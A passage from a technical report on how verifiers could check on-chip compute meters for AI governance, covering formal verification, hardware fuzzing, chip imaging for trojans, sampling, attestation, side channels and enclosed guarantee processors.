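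The addition rule covers every sequence of earlier instructions that fits within the bound. This kind of coverage allowed a similar rule to expose a fault in an unreleased processor capable of starting two instructions at once. An instruction took its input from the wrong place if it followed a conditional instruction whose condition had failed. The shortest program that showed the fault had five instructions, which had to use particular parts of the processor and be aligned in a particular way. Another rule exposed a decoder that wrongly allowed the processor to fuse one instruction with its neighbour. Arm had tests that fusing happened when it should, but testing that it never happens at any other time is much harder. A similar fault in an AI chip could fuse two matrix instructions into one and halve the count.

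Arm used the method on eight processors, from simple microcontrollers to complicated 64-bit designs, and found bugs in all of them that would have been hard to find by simulation. But Reid (2016), in *Finding Bugs versus Proving Absence of Bugs*, says the usual way of running the method can't prove that no bugs remain, because it checks only a finite number of cycles. The checks also left out exceptions, instruction fetching and the memory management unit. This is a large gap because memory systems accounted for close to two-thirds of the bugs that one Arm team tracked, according to Tech Design Forums' *Arm Cortex-A processor team focuses on formal*. The most important check for a usage meter is that no instruction gets lost, duplicated or reordered, and Reid and colleagues verified this for only some of the eight processors.

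RISC-V designers have a free tool of the same kind, riscv-formal. The processor must have a special port that reports each completed instruction and the values it read and wrote. YosysHQ's *Examples of bugs found by RISC-V Formal* lists bugs that booting Linux tends not to reveal, such as mishandling reserved instructions, which should cause an error. Checks normally run to a depth of 10 to 50 cycles, according to the slides *Formal Verification of RISC-V cores with riscv-formal*.

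How much the tool can check depends on the design. The digital design blog ZipCPU (2020) reports attaching it to Ri5cy, an open processor, and finding six bugs in the first 12 time steps, after which the checker made no further progress. *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* reports better results with a different set of tools on two small cores, zeroriscy and ibex. It claims exhaustive proofs for correctly implemented instructions and reports several bugs in each core. A data-centre AI chip is far larger than any of these cores, so a verifier should expect proofs of the meter and bounded checks of some of the circuits around it, not a proof of the whole chip.

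*riscv-formal*, the project's documentation, notes that a core will usually include the special port only during verification, so the design that engineers check differs slightly from the one they build. A dishonest designer could write a meter that counts correctly only when the port is present. According to the documentation, a further check can prove that the versions with and without the port are equivalent, and a verifier should insist on it.

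### Simulating the design

When a design is too big for a model checker, engineers simulate it. Hardware fuzzers run machine-generated programs on both a simulation of the RTL design and an ISA simulator and compare the results (differential testing). Unlike a finished chip, a simulation exposes every internal register, so the fuzzer can keep the programs that reach new states and make variations on them.

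Deciding what counts as a new state is difficult. *ProcessorFuzz* (Canakci, Delshadtehrani et al., 2022) examined an earlier fuzzer, DifuzzRTL, which watches the registers that help to select between paths in the circuit. In the open Rocket core, one of those registers held intermediate results of multiplication and division. Almost any new pair of numbers gave that register a new value, so DifuzzRTL counted ordinary multiplications as new states. After 24 hours, 62 per cent of its apparent progress came from the multiplication unit.

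ProcessorFuzz instead watches the control and status registers, which record information such as the current privilege level and the cause of the last error. It first runs each program on the ISA simulator, which can be 79 times as fast as simulating the RTL design, and then simulates the RTL design only for programs that produce a new change in those registers. On average, it found DifuzzRTL's bugs 1.23 times as fast as DifuzzRTL did, and it exposed eight new bugs in three open processors and one in a reference model. The method has a serious weakness for a verifier because a trigger that exists only in the RTL design has no influence on which programs are selected on the ISA simulator.

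It is hard to say how good these tools are. *SoK*, the survey of hardware fuzzing, found that the developers of several of them claimed improvements over a fuzzer called TheHuzz. TheHuzz is not publicly available, so they had to rebuild it for the comparison. One of the bugs they used lets an open core called CVA6 carry out certain illegal instructions. The original TheHuzz needed 1.81 million tests to find it, while two rebuilt versions needed 93 and 1,480. A later tool, PSOFuzz, needed 74, which is a 20 per cent improvement over the faster rebuilt version or a 24,000-fold improvement over the original.

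The survey also reports that overall coverage of the designs often stays below 70 per cent, and that higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean finding bugs more efficiently. Most of the designs are small compared with commercial processors. Combining methods helps, but an earlier study, *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018), found that even combined methods miss serious bugs. That study drew partly on a 12-week competition in which 54 teams looked for security bugs that the organisers had planted in chip designs.

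Even so, simulation can give a verifier a list of the parts of the design that no test has used, which tests on a finished chip can't. A hidden trigger that has never gone off will probably appear on that list, and somebody can then read the code. For the example meter, the list should be short enough to read in full. Rocket has about 600,000 coverage points, so 70 per cent coverage would leave 180,000 to check.

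### Reference models written by a language model

A mismatch is evidence of a fault in the design or chip only if the reference is right. *SoK* reports that one tool flagged a large number of instructions as undocumented, mostly because of errors in the reference. *LACE* warns that reference models written or extended by a language model can contain subtle errors.

Its solution is to run riscv-formal on the unmodified processor, and again after the language model has added the new instruction. In tests with five new instructions on four small open cores, an average of 72.8 per cent of attempts compiled and passed. The check can still miss errors, because it relies on a small reference model of what the new instruction should do. If a language model misreads the specification and writes both the circuit and the check from the same misreading, the faulty circuit will pass. The rules for a usage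 meter take up only a few lines, so there is little reason not to have people from both sides write them.

### From the layout to the silicon

Even if a design passes all of these checks, the factory can still make something different. The verifier first needs to confirm that the layout, the file that tells the factory where everything goes, matches the checked RTL design. Chip companies have standard tools for this. Someone then has to compare the layout with actual chips.

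*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reports the best-known public trial. The researchers had four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing processes (a smaller number means a newer process with smaller features), and the layout of each. They couldn't alter finished chips, so the red team made ten changes to each layout instead, which left ten differences between chip and layout, just as altering the chip would have. The blue team then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

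Chip designers build most of a layout from standard cells, which are ready-made circuits for simple operations such as "and" or "not". Filler cells fill the gaps between them. To see the cells, the blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software aligned the thousands of pictures with the layout, then searched for working cells where the layout had only filler, and for cells that looked different from others with the same label.

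| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers expected a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to improve the results.

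These are good results for small chips. The area examined on the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre, while Nvidia's H100 covers roughly 800 square millimetres. At the same rates, a single microscope would need more than three years to image one H100, and the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. The H100's cells are also smaller and more densely packed. Imaging only the meter and the circuits connected to it would be much more practical, if the designers have kept them together in one part of the chip.

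The red team placed its changes at random, and an attacker would choose more carefully. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to see whether sharper pictures would solve the problem. Their improved software found all 40 changes, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But when they compared every type of cell with every other type of the same width, they found cells in all four processes that do different jobs but look the same or almost the same from the back. The 28-nanometre process had the most, including five pairs that their method could not tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as features shrink.

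The proposed remedy is for designers to avoid the confusable cells, so that any swap an attacker makes leaves a visible difference. Banning nine types of cell from a small 28-nanometre processor increased its area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. The ban has to be in place before manufacture, so a verifier who wants to image chips later should ask for it while the specification is still under discussion.

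Both studies leave out two kinds of alteration. The images show the lowest layer, so they wouldn't reveal a change made only to the wiring above it. An attacker may also be able to alter the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing any shapes. Dorschel and colleagues mention microscope methods that can show such differences, but expect them to be costly and difficult to apply to a whole chip.

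### Looking without destroying

X-rays can show a chip's interior in three dimensions and leave it intact. The finest images come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays. Researchers have imaged chips made with a 22-nanometre process at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres, according to *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022). *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites a resolution of 19 nanometres for a 16-nanometre chip imaged by a team at the Swiss Light Source.

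Few verifiers have a synchrotron, and laboratory X-ray machines are much less precise. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory machine that can image features 160 nanometres across, while most commercial machines manage 300 nanometres to a micrometre. The smallest features of the latest chips are under 10 nanometres, according to *A tabletop x-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (2022). Inspectors still normally use electron microscopes for the finest detail, and this destroys the part of the chip they examine.

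*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes a simpler way to examine a chip, using infrared light while the chip is still on its circuit board. This method is too coarse to identify single cells, but it could presumably show whether the large blocks of circuitry are where the layout puts them. A verifier could afford to inspect every chip this way.

### How many chips to take apart

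Since close examination destroys the chip, the verifier has to examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips are altered. As with clean tests, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is 0.99^*n*, and the verifier wants this to be at most 5 per cent:

```
1% altered:                        0.99^n   <= 0.05     n =   299
0.1% altered:                      0.999^n  <= 0.05     n = 2,995
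1% altered, examination
catches 90% of altered chips:      0.991^n  <= 0.05     n =   332
```

In the last line, each chip has a 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 chance of being both altered and caught.

The share of altered chips to look for depends on how much the prover needs to hide. The table below applies to the 10,000 chips with the example meter. It assumes that the altered chips run at full speed, that their meters record nothing, and that the examination never misses an alteration.

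| Time taken to hide 10^25 operations | Altered chips needed | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3,859 | 7 |
| 1 year | 318 | 93 |
| 3 years | 106 | 282 |

A prover in a hurry therefore needs so many altered chips that a very small sample will include one. A sample of 299 is about right if the prover spreads the work over the chips' whole working life. Sampling enough chips to find one altered chip in 1,000 would be excessive here, because ten chips would take about 32 years to do 10^25 operations.

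The calculation assumes that the verifier draws at random from a complete list of the chips. It is invalid if the prover supplies the sample or leaves 200 chips off the list. The prover must also be unable to swap or alter chips between the draw and the examination, or to alter the remaining chips afterwards. Seals and tamper-evident enclosures help prevent this. The formula treats the supply of chips as unlimited, but this makes little difference. For exactly 100 altered chips among 10,000, the required sample is 294 chips instead of 299.

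The 90 per cent figure is the weakest assumption. The formula assumes that the examiners' chance of noticing an alteration is independent for each altered chip, which is reasonable if they miss alterations because of random problems such as dust. But if the alteration swaps two cells that look identical, the examiners will miss it on every chip, and examining 332 chips is no better than examining one. A larger sample also doesn't help if the prover has altered the layout itself, because every chip is then wrong. In that case one chip is enough, provided the examiners have an honest layout to compare it with and can see the difference.

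Sampling is also slow. Imaging one square millimetre of a chip takes 36 hours, so one microscope would need about 15 months to image 299 chips. If the software flagged unaltered cells at the same rate as on the 28-nanometre chip, it would flag more than 100,000, and somebody would have to look at each of them. The prover would also lose 3 per cent of its chips. Sampling 93 chips would take less than five months and would still be likely to catch a prover who tried to hide 10^25 operations within a year.

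### Secret designs and small open ones

Most of the research described here used open designs or chips the researchers had designed themselves. The companies that make the main commercial processors don't publish their RTL designs, and *SoK* notes that this rules out RTL fuzzing by outsiders. An AI chip's design is among its maker's most valuable secrets, and the prover may not be the maker. For example, a company that has bought 10,000 chips from Nvidia can't show anyone their design.

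One compromise is for the verifier's engineers to check the design on the chipmaker's premises, under supervision. They would run the model checker with their own rules and leave with only the results and a digital fingerprint of the layout. The fingerprint would keep the chipmaker from later supplying a different file, undetected, for comparison with the chips. The engineers would have to trust the chipmaker's computers or bring their own, and a visit of a few weeks would give them little time to understand an unfamiliar chip.

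Imaging requires less disclosure than reading the RTL. Puschner and colleagues published reduced versions of their layouts, which give each cell's position and label. Other researchers could still use these to look for alterations. But the images also reveal part of the design, so the chipmaker may object to them too.

The alternative is to make the meter a separate, small circuit and publish its full design, keeping only its signing key secret. Both sides could then check the RTL design with their own tools for as long as they liked. They could prove that it follows its rules in runs of any length, ban cells that are easily confused with each other, and publish the layout of the square millimetre or so that the examiners will photograph. Publication may help an attacker find a mistake, but a prover who helped design the meter would know about the mistake anyway, so secrecy would hide it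 only from the verifier.

An open design can still contain bugs. ProcessorFuzz found eight new ones in three open, widely used processors. Openness helps only if somebody competent checks the design, which is more likely when the circuit is small.

An open meter also depends on the secret chip around it, because the matrix unit sends the signal that a matrix instruction has completed. If the matrix unit has a second mode in which it does the work without sending the signal, the meter will miss that work even though the meter itself is working correctly. The supervised reading could focus on this connection. The verifier's engineers would trace the signal to its source and use the model checker to determine whether the matrix unit can ever deliver a result without sending it. This is a much smaller job than checking the whole chip, but the chipmaker would still have to let the engineers see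 part of its design.

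## Checking isolation, firmware and the signed report

Even if the example meter has passed every check so far and its register holds the right count, the verifier can't see that register. The verifier receives a file that the chip's firmware assembles, so a mistake or forgery between the register and the verifier can make an accurate meter useless.

### From the register to the verifier

At the end of each hour, firmware on a small management processor inside the chip reads `count`. It adds the previous reading, the time and a fresh number, which is a random number that the verifier has just chosen and sent. The root of trust then signs the result. This is the small part of the chip that holds its secret key and checks its firmware at start-up. A new chip that does 10^21 operations in September might end the month with this report:

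```
Chip:            4071
Firmware:        fingerprint of version 12
Report:          720
Period:          30 September, 23:00 to 24:00
Fresh number:    8146 2093 5577 0318
Opening count:   243,741,000,000,000,000
Closing count:   244,080,000,000,000,000
Signature:       (covers everything above)
```

| Step | What must be true | Evidence a verifier can get |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware reads the count | It reads all of the right register and can't change it | The source code, runs on a formal model and perhaps a proof |
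| Firmware adds the time and fresh number | The report is new and leaves no gap | The verifier's own clock and the previous report |
| The root of trust signs | Nobody else has the key, and only approved firmware can use it | The maker's certificate, independent reviews and proofs of some parts |
| The verifier checks the file | The signature, firmware, fresh number and counts are all in order | Its own software, which it can test freely |

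Even reading the register can introduce an error. If the management processor handles 32 bits at a time, it has to read a 64-bit count in two halves. Suppose the count is 4,294,967,295, so the upper half is 0 and the lower half is all ones. The firmware reads the upper half as 0. Then another matrix instruction completes and the lower half wraps round to 0 before the firmware reads it, so the firmware reports a count of zero.

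At full speed, the lower half wraps round every 18 milliseconds. With 10 nanoseconds between the two reads, about one reading in 1.8 million would be wrong, or four a month across 10,000 chips. The next report would correct the total, so a prover would gain little from the error, but a verifier could waste weeks investigating it. The usual fix is to read the upper half again and start over if it has changed.

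The fresh number stops the prover from preparing reports in advance. If the verifier sends it at noon and gets the report back two seconds later, the root of trust signed the report within those two seconds, whatever time the chip's clock shows. Each report opens with the previous report's closing count, so the verifier can catch a slow clock or a gap in the record by sending a fresh number once a day rather than every hour.

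### What a valid report establishes

If the root of trust works properly, a valid report identifies the chip and the firmware it was running, but it doesn't show that the count is right.

| Problem | Does the report fail the verifier's checks? |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes a digit in the file | Yes, because the signature no longer matches |
| The prover sends an old report again | Yes, because the fresh number is wrong |
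| The owner loads altered firmware | Yes, if the root of trust records the fingerprint correctly |
| The approved firmware has a bug that loses work | No |
| The counter misses half the instructions | No |
| Somebody has copied the chip's key | No |

The last row makes the origin of the key important. According to the software company Edgeless Systems, every Nvidia H100 has its own private key, burned into tiny fuses during production, and Nvidia's certificate authority certifies the matching public key. A verifier who relies on this must trust that nobody kept a copy of the private key and that Nvidia has certified only keys inside real chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme in which the chip generates its own key pair and shares the public key before any measurements begin. The verifier could then watch each chip generate its key and keep its own list of public keys.

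### Starting up with approved firmware

A modern AI chip starts by running a short program that the factory built in permanently. This program checks the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the next one, and so on. Engineers call this secure boot. In measured boot, the chip also records a fingerprint of each piece before running it, so that an outsider can find out which signed version is running.

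Attestation is a signed statement of a device's identity and firmware. Nvidia has authenticated its GPUs' start-up firmware since the Volta generation, and it added firmware revocation over the next two generations. With Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, it added an on-chip root of trust and measured boot.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the company that owns the server. The customer's software runs in an isolated virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine's driver and the GPU's firmware agree on an encryption key, and the GPU then provides its attestation report. Programs can run on the GPU only if the report passes. The verifier therefore depends on the Intel or AMD processor as well as the GPU, at least if its checking software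 runs in the virtual machine.

Nvidia says attestation proves the GPU is genuine and is running authentic Nvidia firmware. That is a useful starting point for a meter, but attestation doesn't report usage. Someone would still have to write firmware that reads a protected count and includes it in the signed data, and Nvidia would have to sign that firmware.

Nvidia's signature isn't enough for a verifier, because Nvidia could sign firmware that halves the count. The verifier needs to read the source code, compile it and check that the result's fingerprint matches the one in the attestation report. This works only if compiling the same source always produces exactly the same file. In *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) warn that auditors may find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to check than firmware on a separate processor designed for the purpose. The processor they propose could reject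 any update that lacked approval from enough of the named parties. If both the prover and the verifier had to approve, neither could change the meter's firmware alone.

Old firmware can be a problem even if everyone once approved it. Suppose version 11 loses the last minute of every hour and version 12 fixes the bug. A prover might want to go back to version 11, which still has a valid signature. With rollback protection, the chip keeps a minimum version number in secure memory and refuses anything older.

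Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* has a rule of this kind for its Hopper systems. Once users of the confidential mode have installed firmware version 1.8.0 or later, going back to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". This could mean that the chip refuses the older version or only that Nvidia advises against it. A verifier can find out by trying to install the older version, and should reject reports from version 11 either way.

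### What people have proved about roots of trust

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a root of trust depends on "immutability and formal verification". The published proofs cover separate parts of the path from counter to signature, and none seems to cover it all.

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust built around the small Ibex processor core. The exhaustive Ibex proofs mentioned earlier check instructions against the RISC-V specification. They are good evidence that the core will correctly execute an addition in the start-up code, but they don't cover whether that code checks the right signature or whether other circuits keep the key secret.

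Caliptra is an open root of trust that chipmakers can build into data-centre chips, including GPUs. CHIPS Alliance's presentation *Caliptra* (2025) lists identity, measured boot and attestation as its functions, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as its founding companies. Microsoft says that Caliptra has had independent reviews and "formal verification by third-party firms". That could mean verification of one encryption circuit or of everything between a reset and a signature, so a verifier should ask for the list of proved properties and the exact version they apply to.

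Signing code is easier to verify because official standards define what it should compute. Apple has published proofs that its code for two new algorithms matches the American standards FIPS 203 and 204. One of the algorithms, ML-DSA, produces signatures that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's 2.1 release also includes ML-DSA, with measures against leaks, but Apple's proofs cover only Apple's code. Even a proof of Caliptra's own version would show only that it signs correctly, not that the count it signs is true.

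Researchers have also studied the processors that confidential computing relies on. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) covers AMD's system for isolating virtual machines. It cites one study of whether Intel's equivalent, TDX, keeps memory private and unaltered, and another of TDX's attestation. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the other. Intel is also pursuing proofs of its firmware. According to Huang (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Proofs*, the company attacks its own firmware as well, because no single approach is sufficient.

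Recent flaws support that view. The public vulnerability database OSV lists one in Caliptra that let modified firmware run while attestation still reported the original's fingerprint. It was in the built-in start-up code, which is hard to fix once chips have left the factory. An attacker first had to gain control of other firmware on the chip, but a prover who owns the machine may be able to do that. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes AI agents that find and reproduce vulnerabilities in the firmware and RTL designs of roots of trust. Verifiers could run such tools on an open design before agreeing to it, and should expect provers to do the same.

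### Keeping the workload and the meter apart

The workload must not be able to change the count or read the signing key. The reports also must not reveal what the workload was doing, or no developer will want the meter in its chips.

Most of this reduces to one rule that the verifier and the prover can both test. If two programs complete the same number of matrix instructions in an hour, their reports should show the same increase in the count, whatever data they used:

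```
Program A:  1,000,000 matrix instructions on random numbers
Program B:  1,000,000 matrix instructions on a secret model

Increase in the count after A  =  increase in the count after B
```

If two programs with the same matrix instructions increase the count by different amounts, something else about the programs has affected it. The cause might be a hidden trigger that reacts to a number in a register, which the verifier would object to. It could also be a circuit that skips zeros, which the prover would object to because the report then reveals something about its data. With access to the RTL design, a model checker can analyze two copies of the circuit together and search for any pair of programs that have the same matrix instructions but produce different increases. Tests on the finished chip can cover only a sample of pairs.

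The count can reveal information even when it follows the rule. Suppose a developer runs one job of 700 training steps and another of 900, and each chip completes 5 billion matrix instructions per step. The totals are 3.5 trillion and 4.5 trillion. The largest number that divides both is 500 billion, which is the count for 100 steps. With a few more jobs, the largest common divisor would probably fall to 5 billion, the count for one step, which is a clue to the size of the model.

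The chip can keep the exact count and round it down to the nearest trillion in each report. The error in the total never exceeds a trillion instructions, or about 4 × 10^15 operations, however many reports there are. Calibration runs would need to be longer, since the verifier could no longer see a difference of one instruction.

The signature itself could also leak the developer's data. Some signing methods use a new random number for each signature, and malicious firmware could replace that number with a few bits of the data. If the agreed method uses no randomness, the developer can have the chip sign the same text twice and check that the signatures are identical.

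Nvidia regards its existing performance counters as a risk of this kind. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the full confidential mode disables them because they could reveal how the device is being used. A separate developer mode leaves them on. A usage meter built from those counters would therefore stop working in the mode that offers the most protection. This is another reason to give the meter a separate counter that only the meter's firmware can read and the chip rarely reports.

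The confidential mode also closes some ways of interfering with the chip. It disables the debug port and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. This helps protect the count, but it also prevents the verifier from using the debug port. Tests run with the port open apply to a chip in a different mode, so the verifier should repeat the important ones with the port closed.

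### Testing for leaks between programs

A processor can keep one program from reading another's memory and still leak information between them. For example, a program that reads a secret location leaves a copy of the data in the cache, which can affect how long another program's reads take. Such indirect traces are called side channels. A workload might use a side channel to learn the meter's signing key, and another customer might use one to learn about the workload.

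Nobody can predict every trace that a modern processor leaves, so researchers write a leakage model, which states what an outsider may be able to learn. They then look for two inputs that should be indistinguishable according to the model, run both on the chip and compare the traces:

```
If    Model(program, input 1)  =  Model(program, input 2)
then  Chip(program, input 1)   =  Chip(program, input 2)
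```

A single pair of inputs that satisfies the first line but violates the second refutes the model. The tester compares the chip only with itself and so doesn't need to predict what the cache should contain.

*Validation of Abstract Side-Channel Models for Computer Architectures* presents a tool for this called Scam-V. The researchers tested it on the Arm processor in a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. The processor's data cache has 128 sets, each holding up to four blocks of data. One leakage model divided the sets into a private part and a part that an attacker could inspect. Under this model, a program using only the private part would leave no trace in the other.

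In one counterexample, a short program read several evenly spaced locations, starting near set 2 with the first input and set 51 with the second. In both runs, the program's own reads stayed within the private part, which ended at set 60. But the processor detected the regular spacing and fetched more data in advance. In the second run, this prefetching extended past set 60 into the part that the attacker could see.

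| What the attacker can see, according to the model | Type of program | Experiments | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets 61 to 127 | Evenly spaced reads | 36,160 | 3,460 |
| Sets 64 to 127 | Evenly spaced reads | 37,843 | 0 |
| The set and block of every access | Random | 20,256 | 0 |
| The set and block of every access | Series of reads | 23,120 | 5 |
| The set and block of every access | Reads aimed at a suspected quirk | 23,290 | 16 |

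Thousands of the experiments in the first two rows were inconclusive. The researchers suspect that the second row is clean because set 64 begins a new page of memory and the processor doesn't fetch ahead across pages. In the last row, the processor had an undocumented quirk that sometimes made it throw out a block even though its set still had room.

The tests in the third row found no counterexamples, so the rule of three puts the rate below about 1.5 in 10,000, but only for random programs. For series of reads, Scam-V found about 2.2 counterexamples in 10,000.

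Scam-V also exposed an error in a widely used formal model of the Arm instruction set. In the model, the instruction "Compare and Branch on Nonzero" jumped when the register held zero instead of a nonzero value. Projects had already based formal analyses on this model.

Faster processors leak in more ways because they guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, illustrate this with a program like the following:

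```
read list A at position x
if y < 10:
    read list B at position y
```

When *y* is 20 or 30, the program should never read list B, so a model without guessing predicts the same trace for both values. But the processor may guess that *y* is below 10, read list B at position 20 or 30, and then discard the result. The cache still keeps a copy, and the copy's position depends on *y*.

Revizor searches for such pairs on Intel processors by generating random programs and inputs. Against the strictest model, it found four known types of leak, each in an average of 5 to 73 minutes. It also found two new variants, in which how long a division took affected what ended up in the cache. On one processor, it detected a known flaw in the hardware fix for an earlier family of leaks.

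Leaks of this sort are easier to find than hidden triggers because many different programs set them off. Still, Oleksenko and colleagues stress that a clean run doesn't prove there are no leaks. In their own tests, one combination of processor and model passed a 24-hour run, but a later check of the software turned up a counterexample.

In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues extended the tool to test the barriers between programs, operating systems and virtual machines. In 88 machine-days of testing on three Intel and three AMD processors, they found four new leaks, with only two false alarms. One leak exposed data from one virtual machine to another, and a second exposed values that the operating system had recently stored.

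AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) recommends new processor firmware together with operating-system updates. According to Microsoft, one of the leaks also affected confidential virtual machines, which are supposed to keep their data from the server's owner. A verifier who ran checking software in such a virtual machine would need to confirm that the prover had installed the updates.

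These tools work on ordinary processors. A version for an AI chip would need a model that could run the chip's instructions, which Nvidia doesn't document. A small, separate meter would be easier to check, because it could have its own memory and share no cache with the workload. Another limitation is that the researchers were looking for accidental leaks, not deliberate ones. A designer who wanted a chip to leak its key could make the leak depend on a rare input, which random tests would be as unlikely to find as any other hidden trigger.

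### Physical access

Since 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines have broken attestation on commercial processors. Petrie and Aarne note that secure boot is not completely resistant to physical attacks either.

Makers are open about excluding some of these. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software attacks, rollback and "basic physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's confidential mode should resist, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. These exclusions don't suit a verifier, though they may suit a customer who rents GPUs from a large cloud company, which would risk its business by taking its own servers apart to spy on tenants. The prover keeps the chips for years, can work on them in private and may be a state with excellent laboratories. It can also stop a chip from reporting, so the allowance for undercounting has to include silent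 chips.

A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows visible damage if somebody opens it, would make physical attacks riskier. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for checking past use, provided nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. An enclosure that disables the chip when somebody breaks in is necessary only for guarantees about future use. Inspectors would have to visit regularly to check the enclosures, and a skilled attacker might repair one.

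The number of chips a prover must break into depends on how the chips store their keys. To hide 10^25 operations in a year, the prover would have to run about 318 of the example chips at full speed and forge all their reports. That would take about 318 separate break-ins if each chip has its own key, but only one if a single break-in reveals a secret that all the chips share.

Forged reports don't change the count inside the chip, so the verifier can also catch them by taking randomly chosen chips to its own laboratory and requesting a new report from each. If the prover has been signing low numbers with a copied key, the chip's real count will be far above the last one reported, even after subtracting the amount the meter adds at start-up. The sample of 93 calculated earlier for altered chips would be enough here too. Unlike imaging, this check leaves the chips intact, so the prover can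 have them back within days. The check fails if the prover can also lower the count inside the chip or swap chips before the verifier collects them.

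## How far the evidence supports particular governance mechanisms

How much evidence is enough depends on what a mechanism is supposed to show and who needs convincing. A chip counter that misses every tenth instruction matters a great deal to a rival state relying on a limit on training compute, but not to an export-control agency that wants to know which country the chip is in.

### On-chip metering

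A meter is supposed to show how many operations a chip has completed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts the proposed designs into three architectures.

The cheapest mechanism reuses the performance counters already in AI chips and adds a limit that a licence can set. A verifier could calibrate these counters now on commercially available chips, but whoever controls the firmware can change their readings.

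A more ambitious design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and shuts off essential circuitry when the allowance reaches zero. The proposal assumes about 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that 40,000 is unlikely to be enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. The design would also be hard to inspect, because the blocks are scattered across the chip and imaging an entire H100 would take one microscope years.

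The remaining architecture puts the counting in a separate processor, which shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip.

The paper rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", its label for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have one. If work started in January 2027, enough chips would have a meter between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

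A verifier could therefore test most clauses of a secure meter's specification, but no secure meter is available to test. The existing evidence covers parts of one, such as ordinary counters that researchers have calibrated and small processor cores that engineers have largely proved correct. This evidence makes it plausible that somebody could build and check a secure meter, but doesn't justify a treaty that depends on one.

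### The guarantee processor and the interlock

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the enclosed design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Inside the enclosure, a *guarantee processor* checks what the AI chip does. It can then sign a statement that a model took fewer than a given number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

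The guarantee processor's design would be public, so both sides could study it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen processors. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. If one had a hidden trigger, the other two would outvote it unless one of them had the trigger too.

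The guarantee processor still needs reliable information about the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne propose an *interlock*, a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter or leave the chip. The guarantee processor reads what passes through the interlock and can treat the AI chip as a black box. It can also redo a random sample of the chip's calculations and compare the results. For this, Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as fast as one of the 192 cores in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would make it a far larger circuit than the example meter.

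With the interlock, the verifier's engineers need to establish that the guarantee processor matches its published design, that the enclosure is intact, and that no data can bypass the interlock. They do not need to trace the example meter's signal to its source inside a secret design, which is the hardest part of checking that meter.

Data could bypass some versions of the interlock. The most promising way for outsiders to add one to existing machines is to replace the network card, but the 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack also exchange data over direct links that don't pass through the card. The verifier would have to seal the whole rack and treat it as a single chip.

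### Counting operations across many chips

Petrie and Aarne work out how interlocks could count the operations behind a model that many chips trained together. Each interlock keeps a log with one line per chip, and attaches the log to all the data it sends. When data arrives, the interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher number for each chip. With two chips, A and B, it works like this:

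```
                            A's log              B's log
A does 2,000 operations     A 2,000              empty
A sends its result to B     A 2,000              A 2,000
B does 1,000 operations     A 2,000              A 2,000, B 1,000
B sends its result to A     A 2,000, B 1,000     A 2,000, B 1,000

Operations behind A's data:  2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000
```

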